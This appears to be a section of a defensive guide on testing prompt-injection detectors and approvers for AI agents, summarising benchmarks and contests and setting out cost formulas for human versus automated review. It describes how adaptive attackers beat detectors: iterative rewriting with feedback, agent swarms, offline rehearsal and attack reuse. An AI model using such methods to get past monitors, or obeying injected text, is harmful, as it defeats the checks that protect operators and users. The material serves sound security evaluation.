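Neither miss rate applies directly to another company's agent. An operator whose users give vague instructions about shared systems should expect more misses than Anthropic found, and one whose agent works on a single person's code may see fewer than Ji and colleagues did.

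### Commands that don't reveal their effects

A model given only the text of a command, like a person reading an approval prompt, can't determine what a script will do when it runs. *Shall We Approve?* reports a test of how much harm gets through as a result.

The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each with a safe task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also built their own approver, Caper, which runs the command in a sandbox, then gives a language model a short report of the effects, such as files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

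| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | |
| Qwen3Guard, a guard model | 67.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, Caper's model prevented most of the harm only by also blocking 61.8% of the safe twins, but with the report it could distinguish most dangerous commands from safe ones. The report raised the API cost from $17 to $19 per 1,000 tasks and didn't lengthen the median approval time of 3.2 seconds. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

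Small differences between the other approvers mean little, because each ran every task only once. Qwen3Guard, for example, blocked nothing, yet the harm rate with it was four points lower than with no approver. The test also used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier and a GLM model as the agent, so auto mode's 62.7% doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships.

On a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, where the harm was less deliberately hidden, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks without an approver, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The danger came from an injected instruction in 275 of the 682 tasks, so this benchmark is closer to a test of prompt injection.

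Caper can't undo effects outside its sandbox, so it disables network access while it tests a command. This suits running a build script better than sending an email, which the agent can't do as a test and then undo. Caper also observes only one run, and a harmful tool may do nothing harmful the first time.

### Setting a threshold with logged traffic

A published error rate depends on the developer's threshold and traffic. An operator can choose its own threshold by running the detector on stored emails or actions and recording the scores. If 10,000 emails arrive each day and staff can investigate 20, the threshold should be the score that 0.2% of the stored emails exceed. People then need to read the flagged emails, because some may be real attacks.

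Logs normally contain too few attacks to measure the miss rate. The operator can insert known attacks into copies of logged emails and count how many score below the threshold. The final measurement should use a different week's traffic, since a threshold tuned on one sample tends to look better on that sample than on new data. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs to test about 3,000 harmless items without a single false alarm.

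Making auto mode stricter by blocking everything that the first of its two stages flags would reduce its miss rate on overstepping actions from 17% to 6.6%, but raise its false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 8.5%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the stricter setting would cause about 780 extra false alarms for each extra dangerous action it caught. Those false alarms would cost $78 if each led to a 10-cent retry by the agent, or about $810 if each took a minute of an analyst's time. Either cost could be reasonable for a production database and far too high for a test project. The estimate is rough because both miss rates come from the same 52 actions.

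Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, give a general rule for deciding whether to remove a suspicious passage. Let α be the probability that the passage is an attack. Keeping it has an expected cost of α times the loss from an attack, while removing it has an expected cost of (1 − α) times the loss from missing legitimate text. Removal is cheaper when

α > cost of lost text ÷ (cost of lost text + cost of an attack)

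If an attack costs $1,000 and losing a legitimate passage costs $1, the operator should remove any passage with more than a 0.1% chance of being an attack. For a translation service where an attack costs $5 and a missing contract clause costs $500, the threshold is 99%.

A detector's score often differs from α. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless passages, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. If only one real passage in 1,000 is an attack, a passage that scores 0.9 has about a 0.9% chance of being an attack, not 90%. An operator that compares raw scores with the formula's threshold would remove far too many passages.

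The formula covers only two options. An application can also keep the passage but stop the agent from acting on it, or add a warning, as Anthropic's probe does.

### Legitimate text that disappears

Most tests of prompt injection count only successful attacks, so the harm from lost text is easy to overlook. If a model drops a suspicious sentence from a translation, such a test still counts the result as a successful defence.

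Hermon and colleagues built a benchmark called SecFid to measure this. Each of its 1,168 examples contains a planted question or instruction, and the model's response shows how it treated that text. In one example, the task is to list all the universities in a document, and the planted question is which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the planted text answers "California". A model that treats it as part of the document includes Stanford in the list, and a model that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

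In the benchmark, security is the share of examples in which the model didn't obey the planted text, and fidelity is the share in which the model didn't ignore that text. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings, and none achieved both high security and high fidelity. The table includes two defences: SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, and DefensiveTokens, which adds specially optimised tokens to the input.

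| Model | Security | Fidelity | Text treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |

On the smaller model, SecAlign and DefensiveTokens are nearly equally secure, so a test of attack success would give them similar scores. But the model ignored the planted text about twice as often with DefensiveTokens as with SecAlign. Of the injections that the undefended model had obeyed, the model handled 54% correctly with SecAlign and 27% with DefensiveTokens.

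The fidelity figures make undefended models look better than they are. A model that obeys the injection hasn't ignored it, so a hijacked answer can count as faithful. The table's last column is more useful for comparing the quality of the work. By that measure, SecAlign improved both Llama models, even though their fidelity fell by 18 and 26 points. DefensiveTokens made the smaller model worse by both measures.

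Asking models to reason for longer mostly improved security. The highest reasoning setting raised security by an average of 12.6 points and lowered fidelity by 0.9.

In 252 tests with agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never carried out the planted instruction, but they ignored 27% to 47% of the planted content. The defence isn't always the main cause of such losses. The smaller Llama model's fidelity was 40.9% as an undefended agent and 37.3% with SecAlign.

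More training can recover some of the lost text. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model to prefer treating planted text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On document editing, a task left out of the training, the model then ignored the text in 16.8% of examples, down from 53.5%. It still obeyed fewer than 1% of the injections.

SecFid tested changes to the model and its input rather than separate detectors, but a filter that deletes flagged passages can lose legitimate text in the same way. The benchmark also puts a suspicious passage in every example, so its loss rates don't apply to all documents. If one email in 50 contained such a passage and a model ignored 26% of them, as the smaller Llama model did with SecAlign, about 52 of every 10,000 emails would lose text. These losses wouldn't appear in a log of blocked attacks. To find them, the operator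 would have to insert harmless instructions into sample documents and check whether they are kept.

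## Testing the detector against attackers who adapt

Most of the miss rates in the previous section come from attacks that nobody had revised to beat the detector being tested. Real attackers can use adaptive attacks, which they change in response to a particular defence, for example by rewriting an email after a filter blocks it. A score on a fixed list of known attacks therefore overstates how well a detector protects against attackers who adapt.

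### Fixed lists of attacks

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors against a fixed attack and an adaptive one. The 13 sets of tasks included answering questions and summarising reports, and the attacker tried to make the application show a phishing link, an advertisement or a false error message. In the fixed attack, every injected text followed the same template. In the adaptive attack, a small language model rewrote the text, received feedback on whether the detector had blocked it or the application had ignored it, and tried again.

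| Detector | Attack success, fixed template | Attack success, adaptive | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |

Attention Tracker withstood both attacks only by blocking most harmless documents as well, which is why the last column falls to 15%.

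Geng and colleagues also ran the detectors on two older benchmarks, where PromptGuard and PIGuard cut the attack success rate to 0%. An adaptive attacker beat the same two detectors in 92% and 79% of cases, respectively, so a buyer who saw only the older benchmark scores would expect far more protection than the detectors provide against such an attacker.

Developers often train detectors on published attacks, so a test on similar attacks mostly measures how well the detector learned its training material. Researchers can also filter out the hardest attacks when they choose test cases. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair is a page with an injection, usually one found on a real website, and the same page without it. To choose the injections, the researchers asked three language models twice each whether a candidate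 page contained one, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes. The benchmark therefore excludes any injection that all three models miss. One of the three, GPT-5.5, was also among the models tested, so its detection rate probably overstates its ability.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against users who try to get harmful answers out of a model. The papers that introduced these defences mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

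In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed a text, ran it through the defended system, scored the result and used the best attempts to propose new ones. The researchers chose the search method they thought most likely to work against each defence. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Four of the defences were separate detectors. The automated search had access to each detector's verdict and confidence score. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against PIGuard. The PIArena results for PromptGuard and PIGuard are similar, although the two teams used different searches and protected different models.

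On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. The contestants succeeded in all of them, though a case counted as a success if just one of the hundreds of contestants succeeded. A detector that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against a skilled person.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, so their results don't show how much it costs to beat a detector. For an operator choosing a detector, one that costs $1,000 to beat is much better than one that costs $1, even if a rich attacker beats both 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

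### Results on 2026 models

Newer models resist fixed attacks much better than adaptive ones. *BrowseSafe++* tests seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. Injections copied unchanged from the benchmark succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. An attacker then revised each injection after every failure, up to a total of 64 attempts. Success rose from 2% to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, from 0.5% to 65% against GPT-5.5, and to between 79% and 95% against the other five agents.

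Adapted attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer than when the agent had to change something, such as a file or a message. The success rates were 41% and 8% against Claude Sonnet 5, and 81% and 29% against GPT-5.5.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested still newer models at Google DeepMind. Sixteen attacking agents worked on each of 100 scenarios, shared notes and could make 320 attempts between them. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded:

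| Defended model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |

A tester who used the weaker attacker and stopped at 150 attempts would have found no weakness in Gemini 4 Argon. A stronger attacker making about twice as many attempts succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Because the test used only 100 scenarios, the true success rate could be from about 25% to 44%.

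The researchers switched off Google's separate detectors for these tests, so the table shows results for the models alone. The attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading, and models may be quicker to refuse an obviously harmful one.

In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues left all of Google's protections on and attacked an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. An existing open-source attack tool succeeded on 2 of 80 tasks. Their own method, using the open-weight model GLM-5.3 as the attacker, succeeded on 6, with up to 25 attempts per task. Of these tests, this one is the closest to an attack on a deployed product, but results from so few attempts may not predict the results of 320.

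### The email contest

*LLMail-Inject*, the contest built around a simulated email assistant, is more useful for comparing kinds of detector. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 unique prompts. To succeed, a participant's email had to reach the assistant, get past the defence and make the assistant send a message with the right contents to the right address. Participants knew which defence they faced and learned which steps had worked, but they couldn't read the assistant's replies. In the main phase, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded at every step.

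The organisers compared a Microsoft text classifier, a language model used as a judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal state for signs that an email has changed the model's task.

| Defence | Teams that eventually beat it, in one scenario | Average failed attempts before a team's first success | Main-phase attacks caught when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60.4% |
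| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All defences together | 17% | | 99.8% |

(The last figure combines the three detectors only. The 17% also includes a method of marking outside text so that the assistant treats it as data.)

Replaying old attacks isn't enough to test a detector. The judge caught 99.4% of replayed attacks, yet almost a third of the teams that targeted it got past it. Most of the replayed attacks came from people trying to beat something else, so they weren't adapted to the judge.

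The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, in which nobody beat the GPT-4o-mini assistant with all defences switched on. They made several changes at once, so the effect of each is unknown. The second phase was also shorter and drew about a quarter as many attempts. The attacks had become harder to detect, and the original text classifier caught 42.5% of them, compared with 60.4% in the main phase.

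### When the detector and the agent fail together

The most serious objection to automated detection is that the detector is usually a model reading hostile text, just like the agent it protects, so a text that misleads one may also mislead the other. If it does, the detector adds less protection than one would expect from its miss rate.

The chance that an attack succeeds is

success rate = detector's miss rate × share of missed attacks that the agent obeys

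Suppose a detector misses 20% of attacks, and the agent would obey 10% of attacks without a detector. If these failures are independent, 2% of attacks succeed. But if the detector misses every attack that the agent would obey, 10% succeed, the same as with no detector.

There is some evidence that agents share weaknesses. In *BrowseSafe++*, all seven agents failed on 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.7%), compared with about 12% expected if their failures were unrelated. Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, failed on roughly 314 tasks, and on 90% of these, all six other agents failed too. However, the attacker wrote a different text for each agent, and some tasks are probably easier to attack whichever model does them, so this is weaker evidence that a single text can fool several models.

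In the same benchmark, however, even a second copy of the agent's own model could have caught most of the successful attacks. The researchers asked 15 models to do a task on each attacked page and separately asked them whether the page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognised it in the separate test.

The models' published accuracy and false-alarm rates imply that they recognised about 79% of all the injections on average, only slightly more than the 74% they recognised among those they followed. This comparison is rough because some models followed far more injections than others and so count for more in the 74%. The injections were also unmodified. An attacker who can test against both the agent and the detector will keep revising a text until it gets past both, and Nasr and colleagues report that their search found such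 texts even when several detectors were combined.

### One attack used everywhere

A shared detector also lets an attacker reuse one success. Suppose 1,000 companies each employ a different reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses 1% of attacks. An attack sent to all of them gets past about ten. If the companies instead all use the same detector with the same settings, and it also misses 1% of attacks, most attacks get past none of them. But an attacker who keeps trying until one works can then use that attack against all 1,000.

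Some attacks that beat one model also work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

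*LLMail-Inject* also replayed its contest's attacks on models the contestants had never faced. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 23% on GPT-5.

A provider that finds a reused attack can also block variations of it. In the second phase of *LLMail-Inject*, the organisers blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks as well as exact copies.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A detector that eventually fails can still make attacks take longer. Successful teams in *LLMail-Inject* made an average of 89 failed attempts before beating the text classifier and 506 before beating the judge. If each attempt took one minute, the classifier would take about an hour and a half to beat and the judge more than eight hours. The number of attempts varied a great deal between teams. The averages probably understate the difficulty because they leave out the teams that never succeeded.

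Getting past a detector also seemed to make attacks weaker. In the main phase, the assistant tried to send an email in response to about 19% of the submissions that a detector caught, but only 4% of those that got through. Some that got through may have been mild messages meant to probe the detector. Even so, the detector and the assistant don't appear to fail on the same texts.

SecPO's developers reported a sixfold rise in the cost of a successful attack, but even that would matter little to an attacker who could reuse the same text on thousands of targets. Raising the attacker's costs is therefore a better argument for a detector that guards one company's unusual system than for one that guards a product with millions of identical copies.

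### Giving the detector different information

An attack should be less likely to fool both the detector and the agent if they don't read the same text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that beating several independent signals at once is harder than beating a stronger version of one. The signals do have to be independent. Two classifiers trained on similar data may miss the same attacks if they read the same email.

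A detector can catch more injections by checking the same page in several formats. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of injections in its best single text format, and 87.7% when it checked three formats and flagged a page if any of them looked suspicious. That rule also adds false alarms, since a harmless page has three chances to trigger one.

Anthropic's auto mode goes further and keeps tool results away from its classifier, so a hostile web page can affect the classifier only through the agent's actions. This protects the classifier from the attacker's wording but deprives it of useful context. It also does nothing about attacks that change only the agent's answer, which were the attacks that succeeded most often in *BrowseSafe++*.

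Ordinary program code can be more reliable where the rule is simple enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets held by a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code checked each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filter can search for secrets because the application has a list of them, but the application has no list of misleading statements to search for.

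Misleading statements defeat most detectors. When Geng and colleagues planted false facts in documents instead of instructions, the attack succeeded 81% of the time both without a detector and with PIGuard. Such a text may contain no instruction for the detector to find.

### Spotting repeated attempts

A provider may be able to detect an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts by comparing those attempts with each other. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, developed this idea for image classifiers. Their system stores each account's recent images and converts them into lists of numbers, so that similar images lie close together. When a new image arrives, the system measures its average distance from the nearest stored ones. If the distance is too small, the user is probably making small changes to an image to find a version that fools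 the classifier, and the provider can close the account.

The attacker's cost then depends on how many accounts they need. If a provider closes an account after 50 similar attempts, a search of 320 attempts takes seven accounts. That adds $7 if accounts cost $1 each, or $350 if each must be tied to a verified payment card and costs $50.

Prompt injection is harder to monitor in this way. Two texts can share a purpose without sharing many words, and a group of agents trying different approaches will probably produce fewer near-copies than a single search. In an indirect attack, the attacker may not have an account. Their attempts arrive as emails or web pages in other people's sessions, so the operator has to compare suspicious content across senders and users. That may mean storing private messages for longer than users expect.

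The method can't detect attacks prepared offline, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner say of their own system. Anyone can download an open-weight model and an open-source detector, run both on their own computer and make as many attempts as they like, and the operator sees only the finished attack.

The attacker's copy of the target doesn't have to be exact. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attack model trained against one language model also worked against others not used in its training, while a standard fixed attack succeeded on those targets 0% to 3.6% of the time. If a rehearsed text has a 44% chance of working on the real target, the bottom of the range in the contest above, an attacker needs about two or three emails for one success, and few operators would notice that many.

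An operator can make attackers' rehearsals less accurate by keeping its detector's policy, threshold and scores private. Attackers also gain from seeing how an agent reasons. When Kurakin and colleagues showed Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning to the weaker attacker, the attacker's success rate rose from 0% to 8%. Secrecy only reduces what attackers know, so the operator should also test the system against an attacker who has all of this information.

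### How to run the test

The tester should fix the attacker's budget before starting. A budget covers the number of attempts, the model that writes the attacks, what the attacker knows about the defence and what they see after each failure. An operator might use three:

| Budget for each task | The attacker it represents |
|---|---|
| 1 attempt, no feedback | A stranger who reuses a published attack |
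| 25 attempts, the attacker sees only whether the attack worked | Someone probing the live system |
| 320 attempts, the attacker also sees the detector's verdict | Someone with a private copy |

For each budget, the result to report is

success at k attempts = tasks with at least one success in the first k attempts ÷ all tasks tested

An attacker can have a low chance of success on each attempt but a high chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 320 succeeds is about 80%. Adaptive attempts aren't independent, because the attacker learns from each one, so the tester has to run them rather than calculate the overall chance this way.

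A test with 100 tasks and the largest budget needs up to 32,000 runs. That many runs would cost $4,800 at 15 cents per attempt, the price of the expensive search in the SecPO study, or about $100 at the third of a cent estimated for the cheaper version. If the attacker succeeds on none of the 100 tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

The tester should run the agent first without the detector and then with it, letting the attacker adapt to each setup separately. Reusing the texts that beat the agent alone would again test the detector only against a fixed list of attacks. The tester must also keep the detector's threshold the same for the attacks and for measuring false alarms on ordinary traffic. Otherwise, a setting like Attention Tracker's could wrongly look excellent.

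Teams should repeat the test whenever they change the agent model, the detector, or either one's instructions, and whenever a stronger attacker becomes available. In the first two columns of the table of Gemini results, a stronger attacker raised the failure rate of the same Gemini 3.8 Flash model from 27% to 66%. Rerunning old attacks is a cheap way to check that an update hasn't made things worse, but it doesn't replace searching for new ones. Public contests now follow a similar schedule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of one prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026.

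Human reviewers should be tested on the same attacks as the detector, because an operator can't tell from a detector's 30% failure rate alone whether manual review would be better. Reviewers should see the items at the point where they normally would, mixed with a realistic amount of harmless traffic and without warning of the test. Anthropic's August study tested people and a classifier on the same commands, but no attacker had adapted the commands to either.

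Attacks tuned to beat a detector may be easy for people to spot, which would make reviewers look better than they are. For a fair comparison, the attacker should also get to revise the attacks after seeing which ones reviewers reject. Human review would be too expensive at the largest attack budget, since 32,000 one-minute reviews would cost about $33,000 at the median US security analyst's wage. Reviewing five attempts on each of 100 tasks would cost about $520, and the tester could then compare reviewers with the detector at five attempts per task.

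Human reviewers are expensive to test, which also gives them some protection from attackers. An attacker can copy a detector and practise against it repeatedly, but can't do this with a reviewer such as a company's accountant.

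## Calculating the total cost of each arrangement

An operator can compare manual review with automated detection by adding up three costs for the average item: the price of checking it, the loss from attacks that get through, and the cost of dealing with alerts.

cost per item = k + πmL + [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]h

- k is the price of checking one item
- π is the prevalence
- m is the miss rate
- L is the average loss from an attack that the check misses
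- f is the false-alarm rate
- h is the cost of handling one alert, real or false

The part in square brackets is the share of items that the check flags, which consists of the attacks it catches and the harmless items it flags by mistake. Multiplying the result by the number of items per day gives the daily cost.

L is the average loss per missed attack, including attacks that the agent ignores and that cause no loss. *BASIS* (2026), a paper proposing a detector, counts these separately from missed attacks that take over the model. If the agent obeys one missed attack in ten and each obeyed attack costs $10,000, L is $1,000.

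When a test measures the whole system, the operator can replace m with the attack success rate and L with the loss from a successful attack. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, injections against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. If each success costs $10,000, the expected loss per attempt falls from $1,903 to $583. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

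The formula leaves out the cost of setting up the check. In their work on detecting break-ins to computer networks, Lee, Miller and colleagues list development as a cost alongside operation, damage and response. Spending $50,000 a year to install, test and maintain a detector adds about a seventh of a cent per item for a service with 100,000 items a day, and about 14 cents per item for one with 1,000.

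### A worked example

Suppose an email assistant reads 100,000 messages a day, ten of which are attacks. A person needs one minute to read a message, which costs $1, and five minutes to handle an alert, which costs $5. A detector costs $0.003 per message, misses 20% of attacks and flags 0.4% of harmless messages. These figures are all assumed, though the prices are close to those in earlier sections.

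Having people read every message costs $100,000 a day and takes 1,667 hours of work. Running the detector costs $300. It catches eight attacks and flags 400 harmless messages. Having people handle these 408 alerts costs another $2,040, which brings the total for the detector to $2,340 a day.

Assume for now that people reading everything would catch all ten attacks and never raise a false alarm. Full review would then cost $97,660 more than the detector and stop two more attacks. The loss at which it starts to pay is

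break-even loss = extra cost ÷ extra attacks stopped

which comes to about $48,800 per attack. If the average missed attack costs less than that, the operator saves money by accepting the two misses.

The same calculation applies to the choice between the detector and no check at all. The detector and its alerts cost $2,340 and stop eight attacks, so they pay if the average attack costs more than about $293. The table gives the total daily cost, including losses, at three values of L:

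| Arrangement | L = $100 | L = $10,000 | L = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $1,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Detector, with people handling alerts | $2,540 | $22,340 | $202,340 |
| People read everything and catch all attacks | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| People read everything and catch 13.6% | $100,864 | $186,400 | $964,000 |

The last row uses the catch rate from Anthropic's study of approval prompts. At that rate, full review stops between one and two attacks a day, while the detector stops eight. Full review costs more than the detector and stops fewer attacks, so it isn't worth using however large the loss is. It has a break-even point only if reviewers catch more than 80% of attacks. If they catch 90%, the break-even loss is about $97,700.

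Reviewers paid to read each message for a minute might catch much more than 13.6% of prompt injections, so an operator should use its own reviewers' measured catch rate.

People could also read the 99,592 messages that the detector passes. If they find both remaining attacks, each attack stopped costs about $49,800. If they catch 13.6% of them, the cost per attack stopped is about $366,000. If they do only as well as Anthropic's testers did on the commands the classifier had missed (6 of 116), it is about $963,000.

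Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found a similar division into three ranges. They assumed that failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. One detector was useful only when the proportion of sessions that were intrusions was between about 7 in 100 million and 0.71%. Below that range, the cheapest policy was to ignore every alarm, and above it, the cheapest was to treat every session as an intrusion.

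The best setting for the detector also changed within that range. When intrusions were rarer than one in a million, the cheapest setting caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 0.002% of harmless sessions. In a 1998 test designed to resemble traffic at a US Air Force base, 43 of 660,000 sessions were intrusion attempts. At that prevalence, a more sensitive setting was worth using, which caught 72% of intrusions and wrongly flagged 0.015% of harmless sessions.

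### Why most alerts are false

In the worked example, only 8 of 408 alerts (2%) are real, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.6% of harmless messages. This often surprises people because they think about a test's accuracy and forget how rare the thing it tests for is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, then among a million people, 100 are sick and 999,900 are healthy. The test is positive for 99 of the sick and 9,999 of the healthy, so a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

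He then applied the same reasoning to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − m) ÷ [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day on this network. Even if it catches both intrusions, only about 2% of its alarms are real. The false-alarm rate must fall to one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At that rate, 58% of alarms are still real if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. Because nearly all events are harmless, reducing false alarms raises the share of real alarms much more than improving the catch rate does.

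In the worked example, too, a detector that caught all ten attacks would raise the share of alerts that were real only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most eight of the 99,990 harmless messages.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated how the prevalence of attacks affects prompt injection detectors. They trained a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a common measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. When one input in ten was an attack, 89% of the detector's alerts were real, but when one in 1,000 was an attack, only 7% were. At the worked example's rate of one in 10,000, the figure would be about 0.7%.

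When attacks become rarer, a smaller share of a defence's interventions are justified, but a lower false-alarm rate can offset this. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. If only 0.1% are attacks, the share falls to 8.3%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% brings it back to 47.4%.

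A detector can be worth buying even if 98% of its alerts are false. If an attack costs $10,000, handling the average alert in the worked example costs $5 and prevents an expected loss of $196. Axelsson's base-rate argument is mainly about the person answering the alarms, not about money.

He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Based on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, he argued that most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. If only 2% were real, he expected nobody to care when an alarm went off. Alert handlers who have stopped paying attention let through attacks that the detector caught, which raises the miss rate of the whole arrangement. If the handlers in the worked example recognise only half of the eight attacks, the cost per attack stopped doubles to $585.

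### Volume, prevalence and loss

The number of items determines how many reviewers an operator needs, but it doesn't affect whether reviewing every item is worth the money. If a service grows from 100,000 messages a day to 10 million and one in 10,000 is still an attack, review costs and attacks both grow a hundredfold, so the break-even loss per attack stays at about $48,800.

Reading every message takes far more staff than handling only the detector's alerts. If each reviewer works six productive hours a day, reading 100,000 messages a day takes 278 people, while handling the alerts takes six. At 10 million messages a day, reading everything takes about 27,800 people and handling the alerts takes about 567. A service with 1,000 messages a day needs only three people to read them all, and the detector raises about four alerts a day.

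A small operator could therefore assume that a review team is worthwhile because it is affordable. Reading 1,000 messages a day costs $1,000, which many companies could pay, but it stops only one more attack every 50 days than the detector does. A large operator could make the opposite mistake and reject full review because its total cost is high, even if it would prevent larger losses.

The prevalence of attacks, unlike message volume, directly affects the break-even loss. Suppose 1,000 of the service's 100,000 daily messages are now attacks. The detector catches 800 of them and misses 200. It raises 1,196 alerts, of which 67% are real, and costs $6,280 a day including alert handling. Reading every message still costs $100,000 a day, so if reviewers caught every attack, stopping the 200 that the detector misses would cost about $470 extra per attack.

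An operator may find it easier to estimate the total yearly loss from attacks than to estimate prevalence and loss per attack separately. In the original example, full review costs $97,660 a day more than the detector, or about $36 million a year. Full review is worth the extra money only if the attacks that reviewers would catch and the detector would miss cause more damage than that each year. Many operators could rule this out without knowing how many attacks they receive.

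### The bug-report filter

*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* provides measured error rates for the formula. Its o4-mini filter costs $0.0027 per report, catches 47% of hostile reports and flags 3% of genuine ones. Each hostile report it catches saves an average of $0.87, the cost of running the repair agent on it.

Those savings don't cover the $5 it costs for a person to handle each alert. Even if every alert were real, the project would lose $4.13 per alert. According to the paper, people's time has to be weighed against the savings.

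In the earlier example of 10,000 reports with ten hostile ones, the filter costs $27 and its 304 alerts cost $1,522 to handle. The filter catches about 4.7 hostile reports and saves $4 in agent runs. The net cost is about $1,545, so each catch has to prevent at least $330 of other harm on average for the filter to break even. If 100 of the 10,000 reports were hostile, the break-even figure would be about $36.

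If maintainers would accept one hostile patch in ten, an accepted hostile patch has to cause about $3,300 of damage for the filter to pay for itself. A security flaw in a widely used library could easily cause that much damage, but a file containing the digits of pi probably couldn't.

The project could save the $1,522 by rejecting flagged reports automatically. It would also save $260 by not running the agent on about 300 genuine reports. But it would lose the repairs those reports would have led to, and its accounts would not include the value of those repairs.

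Reading every report for a minute would cost $10,000. If maintainers caught all ten hostile reports that way, each one beyond the 4.7 that the filter catches would cost about $1,600 to stop. The equivalent figure in the email example is much higher, at $48,800, mainly because hostile items are a tenth as common there and the filter misses fewer of them. Human reading is easier to justify for these reports, if a minute is enough to recognise a hostile one.

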